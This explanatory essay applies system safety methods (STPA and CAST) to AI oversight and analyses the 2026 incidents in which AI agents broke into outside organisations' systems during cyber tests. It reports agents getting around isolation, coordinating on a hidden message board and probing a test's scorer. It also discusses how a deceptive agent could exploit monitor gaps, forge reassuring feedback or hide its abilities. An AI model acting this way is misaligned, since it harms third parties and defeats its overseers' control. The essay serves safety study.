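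One of Sourbut's mechanisms needs no misbehaviour by AI at all. As companies automate research, fewer employees know what is going on, so fewer can object or blow the whistle. Suppose that each employee who knows about a dangerous decision has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* employees does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each employee independently had a 5% chance of blowing the whistle, the chance that at least one would do so is 99% among 100 employees and 40% among ten. Employees do not decide independently, since they share managers and fears, so the 99% figure is probably too high. But a company that replaced 90 of the 100 with AI systems would still lose most of its potential whistleblowers, without anyone having decided to weaken oversight.

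Sourbut also hopes that AI can strengthen control, for example by tracing who or what caused an event, or by warning people about manipulation. He recognises that some of these uses depend on AI reliably providing the right capabilities. Each tool would become a new part of the control structure, so an analyst would have to ask how it could fail.

The approach is least precise at the level of society, which has no single process model and nobody who makes its decisions in the way that a company's directors can order a shutdown. An analyst can model named bodies instead, such as a court or a ministry, but diagrams of those bodies may not show a gradual loss of public influence. Sourbut offers a way of looking for weaknesses rather than a completed hazard analysis. He does not report what the institute's modelling found or whether it changed a decision there.

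### A person supervising an AI system

Barrett and colleagues, who worked through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, analyzed a much smaller system in more detail. They describe a human controller who supervises a process that contains an AI. The controller receives feedback on how the process is behaving and can change the AI's instructions, replace the model, add safeguards or shut the system down. The analysis covers only the period when the system is operating.

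They took each part of this loop in turn and asked how the characteristics of AI could make it fail.

| Part of the loop | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | The rules are missing or outdated, or the controller does not apply them | Managers keep a faulty system running because the business depends on it |
| The controller's process model | The controller is wrong about the AI's goals or abilities | Staff give the AI a task that it cannot do |
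| The process containing the AI | The AI does not carry out a command | It gives one goal more weight than its designers intended |
| Commands and feedback | They are late, wrong or missing | A network fault delays a shutdown |

Many of the most familiar causes are on the controller's side of the loop. For example, managers may relax a safeguard after a year without accidents, even though they may just have been lucky. To catch such changes early, Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review whenever somebody alters the system.

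They expect timing to be especially difficult because AI can act much faster than people. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it. The agent will have taken 3,000 actions by then. A better-trained supervisor who needs only four minutes would reduce this to 2,400. If the agent had to wait for approval before any irreversible action, the supervisor's speed would matter much less, although the company would lose some of the benefit of a fast agent.

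Control and safety can conflict. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an AI refuses a command because it correctly recognises that obeying would put the system in a hazardous state. Barrett and colleagues include this among the routes to loss of control, even though refusing would keep the system within its safety constraints. Leveson similarly describes how human operators sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure. But an AI with harmful goals could give the same reason for refusing, which makes it hard for a supervisor to judge the refusal.

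To test their list of causes, Barrett and colleagues invented a case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. Barrett and colleagues found, for instance, that an overseer could miscalculate the agent's error rate, or that adding a keyword could change the agent's behaviour unexpectedly.

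The paper describes its list as straightforward to apply, but the same researchers wrote the list and applied it, and the agency was imaginary. The paper's diagram may also make the feedback look stronger than it is. If the agent missed one plot among a million unflagged messages and the overseers read 1,000 of them at random, they would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. An analyst therefore has to ask how much information each channel in a diagram can carry, as well as whether it exists.

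The analysis has only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded place. The overseers are supposed to keep false alarms within limits, but a wrongful investigation does not count as a loss. An agency could therefore meet its constraints and still harm innocent people, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out managers and regulators above the human controller, malicious people, groups of AI agents, AI that helps the controller, and AI that improves itself. They do not compare their method with others or claim that their list is complete. They call it an open question whether the framework applies to AI far more capable than today's, for which there can be no evidence yet. Most of the excluded cases are central concerns for researchers who study catastrophic risk, so the paper is more useful for running a present-day system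 than for testing those concerns.

They also consider the possibility that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI. They suggest that trying to draw a control structure could still help designers realise that they should not build such a system. This would be valuable only if the designers, or somebody with power over them, treated a failed analysis as a reason to stop.

### An AI agent inside a company

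*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The setting comes from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a control safety case. The analysis joins the two senses of control by applying Leveson's method to safeguards designed for an uncooperative model.

Mylius listed six losses, including stolen intellectual property, lower productivity and damage to the company's reputation. He assumed that earlier work on threats had identified 18 hazards, and followed one through the remaining steps as a demonstration. He found technical, human and organisational causes, including some that involved the relationship between a security team and the managers above it.

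He concluded that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss. Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasts by experts, but he found no description of a systematic search for hazards. Experts in a workshop tend to discuss dangers they already have in mind, whereas experts using STPA go through every command.

The evidence for this conclusion is modest. Mylius compared his results with the earlier safety case, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and he did not run a workshop on the same system. He acknowledges that another structured method might have found the same causes. He also worked from a published scenario, so the analysis does not show what STPA would find in a real company. He recommends a better test, in which one or two people apply STPA inside a company, record the cost, and compare the results with the hazards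 the company has already listed.

All six losses in the demonstration are losses to the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to other stakeholders, such as harm to national security. An analysis of loss of control would need to include them, because a company that listed only its own losses might accept a risk that is small for its shareholders but very large for everyone else.

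### When the controlled process can plan

The physical processes in Leveson's examples, such as chemical reactions, may be violent and hard to predict, but their behaviour does not depend on what their controllers want or whether anyone is watching. A capable AI agent could model the people supervising it and choose its behaviour accordingly, for instance by waiting until they look away.

Sourbut argues that safety can become a security problem as AI agents grow more capable and can do a wider range of things. Whether an agent serves a malicious person or pursues a goal that nobody intended, it could in principle act on any level of the hierarchy, for example by deceiving a user, sabotaging research or influencing voters. Safeguard designers would then face an opponent that looks for the weakest safeguard.

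Suppose a monitor covers 19 of the 20 kinds of action an agent can take. If harmful mistakes are spread evenly among them, the monitor misses 5% of the mistakes. An agent that knew about the gap and wanted to avoid the monitor could take all its harmful actions using the uncovered kind. Extending the monitor to half of that kind would halve the share of mistakes it misses, but might not hinder the agent.

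Feedback also becomes less trustworthy when an agent is deceptive, because the agent could produce whatever evidence would reassure its supervisors. Their confidence might then be highest when their process model was most wrong. By contrast, the false signal on the Mars Polar Lander did not depend on what the engineers believed or hoped to see.

The contrast with Leveson's work is partial, because the upper levels of her control structures consist of people and companies, which can lie and lobby. Boeing, for example, suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX. AI would extend this problem to the lowest level, where engineers have usually dealt with valves and aircraft. A single AI system could also try to influence its user, its developers and the public at the same time.

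### Extending STPA to security

One reply is that Leveson's method already covers deliberate attacks. Young and Leveson (2014), in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, proposed applying the method to security risks. Leveson (2020) later argued for a single definition covering both safety and security, and for a broader view of security than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

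This reply works well for deciding what to prevent. A chemical plant must prevent a valve from being opened while its tank is overfull, whether by an operator's mistake or by sabotage. Analysts using STPA also consider worst-case conditions, so they cannot dismiss a dangerous command because an attack seems unlikely.

This hazard analysis is less complete as a way of judging whether a safeguard will hold, because that requires knowing what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *SAFE and Secure* describes another hazard analysis, which includes an explicit model of the adversary. Security engineers can draw on experience with human attackers, but an AI agent's abilities may change with the next version, and the agent might conceal them during tests.

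The agent's position inside the organisation adds to the difficulty. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) uses the classical distinction between safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. An AI agent working against its own company does not fit neatly into either category, because it is part of the system the company wants to protect and may even be writing its own monitoring software.

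STPA and AI control research can therefore complement each other. A company can use STPA to identify which people and programs need protection from the agent's influence. It can then gather evidence about whether the protection works by running tests like those in the safety case by Korbak and colleagues, in which a team makes an agent try to defeat the safeguards. Neither method would be enough if the real agent were much more capable than the one in the test.

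### Managing people who know more

The other reply is that less capable controllers already manage more capable systems. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people who together know and can do far more than the executive. Analysts have also applied STPA to organisations, even though the people in them have thoughts that are hard to inspect, are aware of their situation and can deceive.

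A controller does not have to outthink the system it controls. A chief executive who cannot check an engineer's calculations can ask another engineer to check them, and an auditor can look for fraud without being able to do the accountant's job. Similar arrangements could help a company supervise AI agents whose work its managers do not fully understand.

But these arrangements rely on facts about people. An engineer and an auditor have separate careers, and either might gain from exposing the other. Both work at human speed and can go to prison. Two copies of one AI model might make the same mistakes or share the same unwanted goal, so having one check the other could add little. Barrett and colleagues themselves warn that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in how widely it can deceive. They regard controlling a superintelligent AI as a different challenge from controlling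 an organisation.

Companies also lose control of employees sometimes, and they survive because the damage one dishonest employee can do is usually limited. Comparing AI agents to employees is therefore most reassuring when the agents have roughly human ability and limited access, and work under people who can check them independently. It is much less reassuring when many fast agents also do most of the checking.

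A company can limit an AI agent's access without first determining the agent's goals. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider not only the model but also where people deploy it, what it can do there and what permissions it has. The hypothetical hospital's assistant needs patients' records to draft instructions, but it does not need to write to the managers who decide how many drafts a pharmacist must check. Without that access, it has fewer ways to influence them. The restriction causes the hospital little difficulty until the managers also want the assistant to plan the pharmacists' workload.

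## What developers and researchers do differently

In most of the analyses of AI systems described so far, researchers examined an invented system or a product that other people ran. They showed that people can apply system safety to AI, but not that developers do. Citing Leveson's work is weak evidence that developers have changed their practice. Using a system safety method is stronger evidence, and changing a decision because of the result is stronger still. It is hard to prove that an analysis changed a decision, because one has to know what developers would have decided without it. If the invented hospital limited the number of drafts after an STPA, but had already promised its pharmacists to do so, the analysis would not have changed that decision.

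### What practitioners thought of the methods

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six companies how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and whether safety engineering could help. The lead author interviewed them between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

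Their existing practice was uneven. They usually began by thinking up possible harms, alone or with colleagues from other disciplines, and by reading about similar technologies. Engineers then devised and ran new tests for each project. Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review team or programme, but where participation was optional, only some product teams took part. They also had no agreed definition of a risk. A product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure.

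The people who found risks often had no power to remove them. They tended to work outside the product teams and had to persuade those teams to act. One ethics analyst described the job as "work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". In Leveson's terms, these analysts could provide feedback but could not take control actions.

The interviewer then introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes and was followed by about ten minutes of discussion. The participants welcomed the structure of both methods. They liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and the outcomes those stakeholders want to avoid, and they found its four kinds of unsafe control action useful. They were more familiar with FMEA but noticed that it has no systematic way to consider how people and models interact.

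Some participants also questioned how either method could work for a language model with many uses or no defined use. An ethicist warned that control loops would reduce social relationships to inadequate proxies. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new kind of person. Participants wanted concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before they would try it.

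These were first impressions from people who had never used STPA on a project. The researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals. All of them already worked on social and ethical risks, so they had reason to welcome anything that would bring order to their work. Only two were engineers, and they can't represent the teams that would have to change. A smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, which Rismani and colleagues cite, reached a less favourable conclusion. They interviewed eight people and judged that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

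Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that although either method could make a gender classification program slightly safer, neither would help an analyst decide whether anyone should automate gender classification at all.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI had already tried a method from system safety on Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code so that it could write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex and discussed its hazards. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method in detail.

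Engineers who analyse hazards usually know what a machine can do and how it tends to fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues tested its abilities first. It handled two or three related variables in a program but did poorly with four or more, and it never correctly coordinated processes that ran at the same time.

They then looked for hazards in the model's uses and alignment, the product's design, the law, security, and economic and environmental effects. They rated each hazard for severity and likelihood, and the combination determined what the company should do about it.

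| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| Major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| Minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means halting operations and fixing the problem immediately. "Senior decision" means upper management accepts or rejects the risk. "Review" means the risk is acceptable if managers have reviewed it.

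Khlaaf and colleagues illustrate the method with three hazards. Two of them, biased code and code that adds to a programmer's own bugs, are first rated critical and probable, so the company would have to stop. Safeguards such as better documentation lower the probability to occasional, and senior managers then have to decide. The third hazard, that a malicious group might use Codex to build a weapons system, is rated catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not write anything so large. Limits on use reduce the severity from catastrophic to major, which is odd, since one would expect them to make the event rarer rather than milder. The change does not affect the decision, because both ratings require a review by managers.

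This is an older kind of system safety than Leveson's. Khlaaf and colleagues based their categories of severity and likelihood on a US Department of Defense standard, which they extended to cover harms such as discrimination and manipulation. They listed losses, as an analyst using STPA would, and considered how programmers might come to trust the model too much. But they did not draw a control structure or search for unsafe control actions. They cite two works by Leveson, one about improving the standard risk matrix, the kind of tool they used. By 2023 Khlaaf had left OpenAI and, according to Mylius, was proposing STPA for dangers that arise from interactions between parts of an AI system.

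The analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues is evidence that a developer used the method. It may also have influenced the release of Codex, but they do not report that it did. They list many possible safeguards, from limits on the number of requests to short delays that would encourage programmers to check the code. They do not recommend an order of priority, because costs and capabilities differ between systems, and they do not say how much each safeguard would reduce the risk. Two of their three examples end with a decision for senior managers, but they do not report what OpenAI's managers decided.

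### Google's use of STPA on its services

The best evidence of changed decisions comes from Google's online services, not its work on AI models. Site reliability engineers keep these services running, and their main aim is to prevent outages. In 2021, Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, published an account of an STPA pilot. Mylius reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset.

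That estimate concerns incidents that had already happened. An engineer who knows how a service failed can more easily recognise the defect that caused it, so the pilot is weaker evidence about outages nobody has seen yet.

Google later adopted both STPA and CAST. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that the company's older approach allowed each service a certain amount of failure. This worked for simple web pages, but it doesn't suit losses that must never happen, such as a breach of privacy.

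Their main example is a program that adjusts how much computing capacity each internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program reduces the quota. Reducing it below what the service needs would be unsafe, so the analysts asked how this could happen. The program got its usage figures from a complicated calculation. If that calculation produced too low a figure, the program would work exactly as designed and still leave the service with too little capacity.

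In 2021, a program at Google received a figure that was far too low for an important service and calculated a much smaller quota. It waited several weeks before making the change so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the change caused a significant outage. The Mars Polar Lander was lost for a similar reason, as its software also acted correctly on false information. At Google, however, the hazard lasted for weeks, and a single message to an engineer might have ended it.

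According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, engineers have since used STPA to analyse some of Google's most complex systems, spending a matter of engineer-weeks on each. They report that the engineers found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to problems. Because of these findings, the engineers made some quick repairs and planned other changes to the software.

Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, claims that his team at Google prevented major incidents by using STPA during design. This account comes from the company itself, and a prevented outage leaves no record. An outsider could test the claim by comparing later outages in systems that engineers analysed with STPA and in similar systems that they did not, but Google would have to release the figures.

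None of these accounts describes an analysis of an AI model. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) does concern AI, but it analysed a Google programme that selected training materials on generative AI for the company's staff. It found that divisions took part inconsistently and recommended stronger support from leaders. It also found that the effect of the training was unknown and called for better ways to assess it. STPA helped to improve the programme, but this is little evidence of whether it would make a model safer.

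Google's work on STPA has continued. In March 2026, participants in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) drew a control structure from a guide for on-call engineers as an exercise. Google also employed researchers who studied STPA for machine learning, including four of the seven people who wrote the 2022 interview study. The company therefore had people who knew how to run an STPA and others who knew why it might matter for AI, but they worked in different parts of the organisation.

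### How frontier developers look for hazards

Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks that commit them to extra protection once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Mylius found expert discussions but no systematic search for hazards in the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published in 2024 and 2025.

Such discussions can produce a sensible list of the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, but they are less likely to reveal how a company's own arrangements could fail to stop them. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a security team detects an AI agent trying to send secret code outside the company. The team delays shutting it down because the company wants to finish an urgent project and the team has no authority over the research leaders, a weakness that a test of the agent's capabilities would not reveal.

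A company could use STPA and keep its thresholds. It could start with a danger it already considers serious and look only for the control actions that could lead to it. A less structured remedy is to have someone argue against a plan, as OpenAI proposed for its training runs in September 2026, but the result depends more on what that person happens to think of.

Mylius studied only what companies wrote, and a company might analyse hazards carefully without publishing its method. He also studied particular versions of documents that companies revise, so his finding applies to the frameworks of that period. He recommends that developers name the method they use, which would let outsiders judge how far to trust a claim that the analysis missed nothing important.

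### What the research literature can show

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed AI safety research. It examines which risks researchers address, at any stage from a system's design to its retirement, and which remedies they propose. The reviewers searched the literature using an established protocol, then found more papers through citations.

Neither question concerns where a method came from. A paper on monitoring, for example, would count as research on a remedy whether its authors chose the topic because of a hazard analysis or because they found it interesting. A review of this kind can therefore show whether researchers have broadened their research, but not whether system safety led them to do so.

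The review by Qi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the method is used. It covers 31 papers, or between three and four a year, mostly on vehicles and robots.

Counting citations to Leveson would both overstate and understate the use of her method. The Codex analysis cites her but uses a different method. Google's engineers use her method but report on it in slides, blog posts and talks, many of which a search of academic papers would miss.

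There is also some personal contact between the research communities, though this is weaker evidence than a citation. Dobbe had criticised the first full *International AI Safety Report* for treating safety mainly as a property of models. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists about 70 informal reviewers, including Dobbe, Mylius, AJung Moon, and Abigail Jacobs, a co-author of *Unsafe at any AUC*. Hendrycks is also on the list. Advocates of system safety therefore had a chance to comment on an influential document, but one cannot tell from the list what they said or whether the writers accepted it.

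### Why the method has spread slowly

Cost is an obvious explanation, but the analyses for which people have reported their time were fairly cheap.

| Subject of the STPA | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| A Google service, in the pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months |
| Complex Google systems | Engineer-weeks for each |
| Google's programme of AI training for staff | Three people, about 50 hours in total |
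| A text-to-image model | 10 to 12 hours for each of three stages |

If "part-time" in the pilot meant half-time, the two engineers together did the equivalent of five months of full-time work. A company that trains frontier models could easily spare that much staff time. But the table omits the eight interviews and the workshop that informed the text-to-image analysis. For the insulin system, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon relied on monthly meetings with two specialists over eight months. Analysts also have to update their work when the system changes. Mylius expects companies to save effort by reusing parts of an analysis, but he examined only one scenario and could not measure the saving.

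Training seems to be a greater obstacle than the hours themselves. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes several attempts to teach STPA at the company, beginning with a class of 40 in 2021. When instructors presented accidents such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a typical response was "That's interesting, but I don't see how it applies to my pure software system." Software probably caused the lander's loss, but the engineers wanted examples from systems like their own.

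A later two-day course covered only control structures. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. The company responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials and began work on recorded lessons in which engineers start an analysis as homework.

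Most of the people at Google who registered for the workshop did not use the method, even though they were interested, had experts nearby and could see examples from their own company. The approval of 30 practitioners in the 2022 interviews, after a five-minute introduction, is therefore a poor guide to how many would use it. The proportion could be even lower at an AI company with no STPA specialists.

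Another explanation is that the method does not fit general-purpose AI. The practitioners were right that an analyst needs some idea of how people will use a system. They also complained that a control structure is hard to draw for a machine-learning model, but this matters less if the analyst draws the organisation around the model. Google's software has millions of lines of code, but Holthaus writes that a typical control structure for one of its systems has only 10 to 15 boxes. One with four boxes immediately showed that a program lacked information it needed for its decisions.

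Google's engineers also thought at first that the method did not suit their work, but some changed their minds when they saw it applied to Google's own systems. Frontier developers might do the same after seeing an analysis of a deployed model. The comparison is imperfect because Google can count its outages and usually find their causes, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm from an AI model, and some of the worst possible harms have never happened.

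Company incentives also discourage this work. The practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that companies expected research teams to publish papers and product teams to launch products. A hazard analysis can delay a launch. For a researcher, it requires months of access to one system and may produce a list of problems that interests few people outside the company. Many of the papers Qi and colleagues reviewed adapted STPA instead of using it unchanged. Some changes had technical reasons, but a new version of a method is also easier to publish than an ordinary use of an existing one.

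Secrecy makes it hard to judge how common the practice is. Some of the practitioners could not discuss details because they had promised confidentiality. A finished STPA amounts to a list of ways to cause harm, so a company has good reason not to publish all of it. It might also fear that a court would treat the list as proof that the company had foreseen a problem. The shortage of published analyses is therefore only moderate evidence that companies do not carry them out. The practitioners' unfamiliarity with STPA in 2022 is more direct evidence, at least for their own teams.

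Comparing Google's reliability engineers with those practitioners suggests that authority matters at least as much as knowledge of the method. The reliability engineers are already responsible for preventing outages, hardly anyone disputes that an outage is a loss, and they can change software or get the change into another team's plans. Many of the practitioners had to persuade a product team that their company judged by its launches. Rismani and colleagues point out that when makers of cars and medical devices adopted safety engineering, regulation and the companies themselves also changed. If an AI company introduced STPA without such changes, its ethics analysts would have a better list of hazards but would still need the product team's agreement to act on them.

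## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Google later confirmed three more. System safety has a method for investigating such events, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which is a demanding standard for judging the accounts that followed.

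### How a CAST investigation works

CAST has five parts. Suppose the managers at the invented hospital raised the number of drafts to 1,000 a day, and a pharmacist then approved a wrong dose and a patient fell ill.

| Part | What the investigator does | At the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the facts | Establish the loss, the hazard and the events, without assigning blame | A patient received twice the right dose |
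| Model the control structure | Draw the people, organisations and software that should have prevented the hazard | Managers, software team, assistant, pharmacist and ward |
| Examine each controller's part | Ask what each one did and why it seemed reasonable at the time | The pharmacist had little time for each draft and expected it to be right |
| Find flaws in the structure as a whole | Look for causes that affect several controllers, such as poor communication or cost pressure | Reports of wrong doses never reached the managers |
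| Recommend changes | Change the structure and make someone responsible for each change | Limit the number of drafts and have wards report errors |

An investigator looking for a single root cause could blame the pharmacist who approved the draft or the assistant that wrote it. But retraining either one would still leave the pharmacist with 1,000 drafts a day. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on system safety, calls this mistake "root cause seduction". Investigators settle on an operator's error or a technical fault because fixing it makes them feel in control, and then the same accident happens again.

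The slides also warn against hindsight bias. Once people know how an accident ended, an earlier warning looks obvious, so a CAST investigator has to find out what the person who received it knew at the time.

Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, found that healthcare investigations often focus on front-line staff's mistakes. Wong judged CAST more effective, but found that a lack of time and knowledge makes it hard to use. Leveson was one of the thesis advisers, so Wong's assessment of CAST is not independent.

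AI researchers use "root cause" in another sense. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations of misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, it wants root cause analysis to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A CAST investigator would also ask why the company ran the training that way.

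### The break-ins

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

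According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved in the incidents, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026).

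### Warnings inside the companies

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

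On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service. The team repaired the service and allowed tests to resume on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

Some people at OpenAI therefore had important information in May and June that its leaders lacked in July. In Leveson's terms, feedback existed but did not reach the controllers who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that weaknesses in how the company passed on early warnings had contributed to the incident.

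An investigator using CAST would have to explain why the advice of 27 June was given. OpenAI reports the advice but not the reasons for it. The staff may have underestimated the danger, lacked the authority to stop the test, or felt pressure to finish it. Better training would help in the first case, clearer authority in the second, and a more realistic schedule in the third. The explanation could also protect the staff from unfair criticism, which matters because blame discourages people from reporting problems.

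OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The system reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. But OpenAI improved it using lessons from this incident, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert also might not have been enough, since the staff let the test continue after an alert in June.

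Anthropic, by contrast, missed its incidents because it generally examined only a sample of transcripts after the tests, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. Only six of the 141,006 runs were relevant, so a reviewer who examined a random tenth of the runs would have had about a 47% chance of seeing at least one. The company did not find the April incident until July, when it searched all the runs.

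### Decisions made before the tests

OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on the tests in this incident. It also ran the tests without the instructions and software that accompany its public products. In later experiments, those instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym.

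Some protections could be left out for a reason, since a test of maximum ability is less useful if a safeguard stops the model. That does not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's technical report does not identify who accepted that risk. It mentions the company's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee as reviewers of the response. A CAST investigator would also ask what they had known about the tests beforehand.

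The choice of test, ExploitGym, mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Some agents found the creators' paper online during the test, so the people running the test could have read the paper too.

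OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. But these factors were connected. Persistent agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to search for another way to succeed, and that search led them to the message board. Leveson makes a similar point about the failures at Bhopal.

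None of the companies directly describes schedule pressure. Anthropic comes closest in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which says that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. These environments are the tasks and simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error. In April, Anthropic stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, although Anthropic does not explain what drove the pace or who could have slowed it.

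Anthropic also tested whether such faults could lead to dangerous behaviour by training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

The experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments, so it does not show how much damage a smaller share would do in ordinary training. It does suggest that a company's pace of work can affect a model's behaviour, and an investigation that examined only the model would miss that possible cause.

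### A contractor with four customers

Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests with Irregular, an outside company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also broke into outside organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Google's three incidents, which took place in May, also involved Irregular, according to Willison.

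Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company says that Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with its partner. Claude then treated real systems as part of the exercise, though Anthropic is still investigating how far the model realised that they were real. In Leveson's terms, both Anthropic and Claude had a wrong process model. A CAST analysis would examine which company was responsible for checking the connection and whether the other knew.

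Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for its incident, in a statement quoted by Willison. Google emphasised that its model ended each intrusion after working out that it had entered a real company's systems. If so, stopping limited the harm, but the model had already guessed passwords or used credentials it had found. Neither company explained in its statement how it supervised its contractor, though a reply to the press would be expected to cover less than a full report.

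Irregular said that its error was not a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed environment. It later published findings from an internal investigation, but according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the findings added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not include the number of incidents.

The shared contractor could have been a common cause of failures at all four developers, but it could also have helped them learn from one another. If someone had noticed Anthropic's incident in April and warned Irregular's other customers, those customers might have checked their own tests before May.

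### The limits of METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at the company, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes.

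OpenAI said that a primary driver of the incident was agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

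METR's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. The alarm on 27 June fell within that period, but none of the seven questions concerned how staff had responded to it.

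OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report notes every important removal. METR also acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator who depends on a company's invitation cannot easily insist on asking about its management.

The table compares the published accounts with some of the subjects that CAST would cover.

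| Subject | OpenAI | METR | Anthropic | Meta and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
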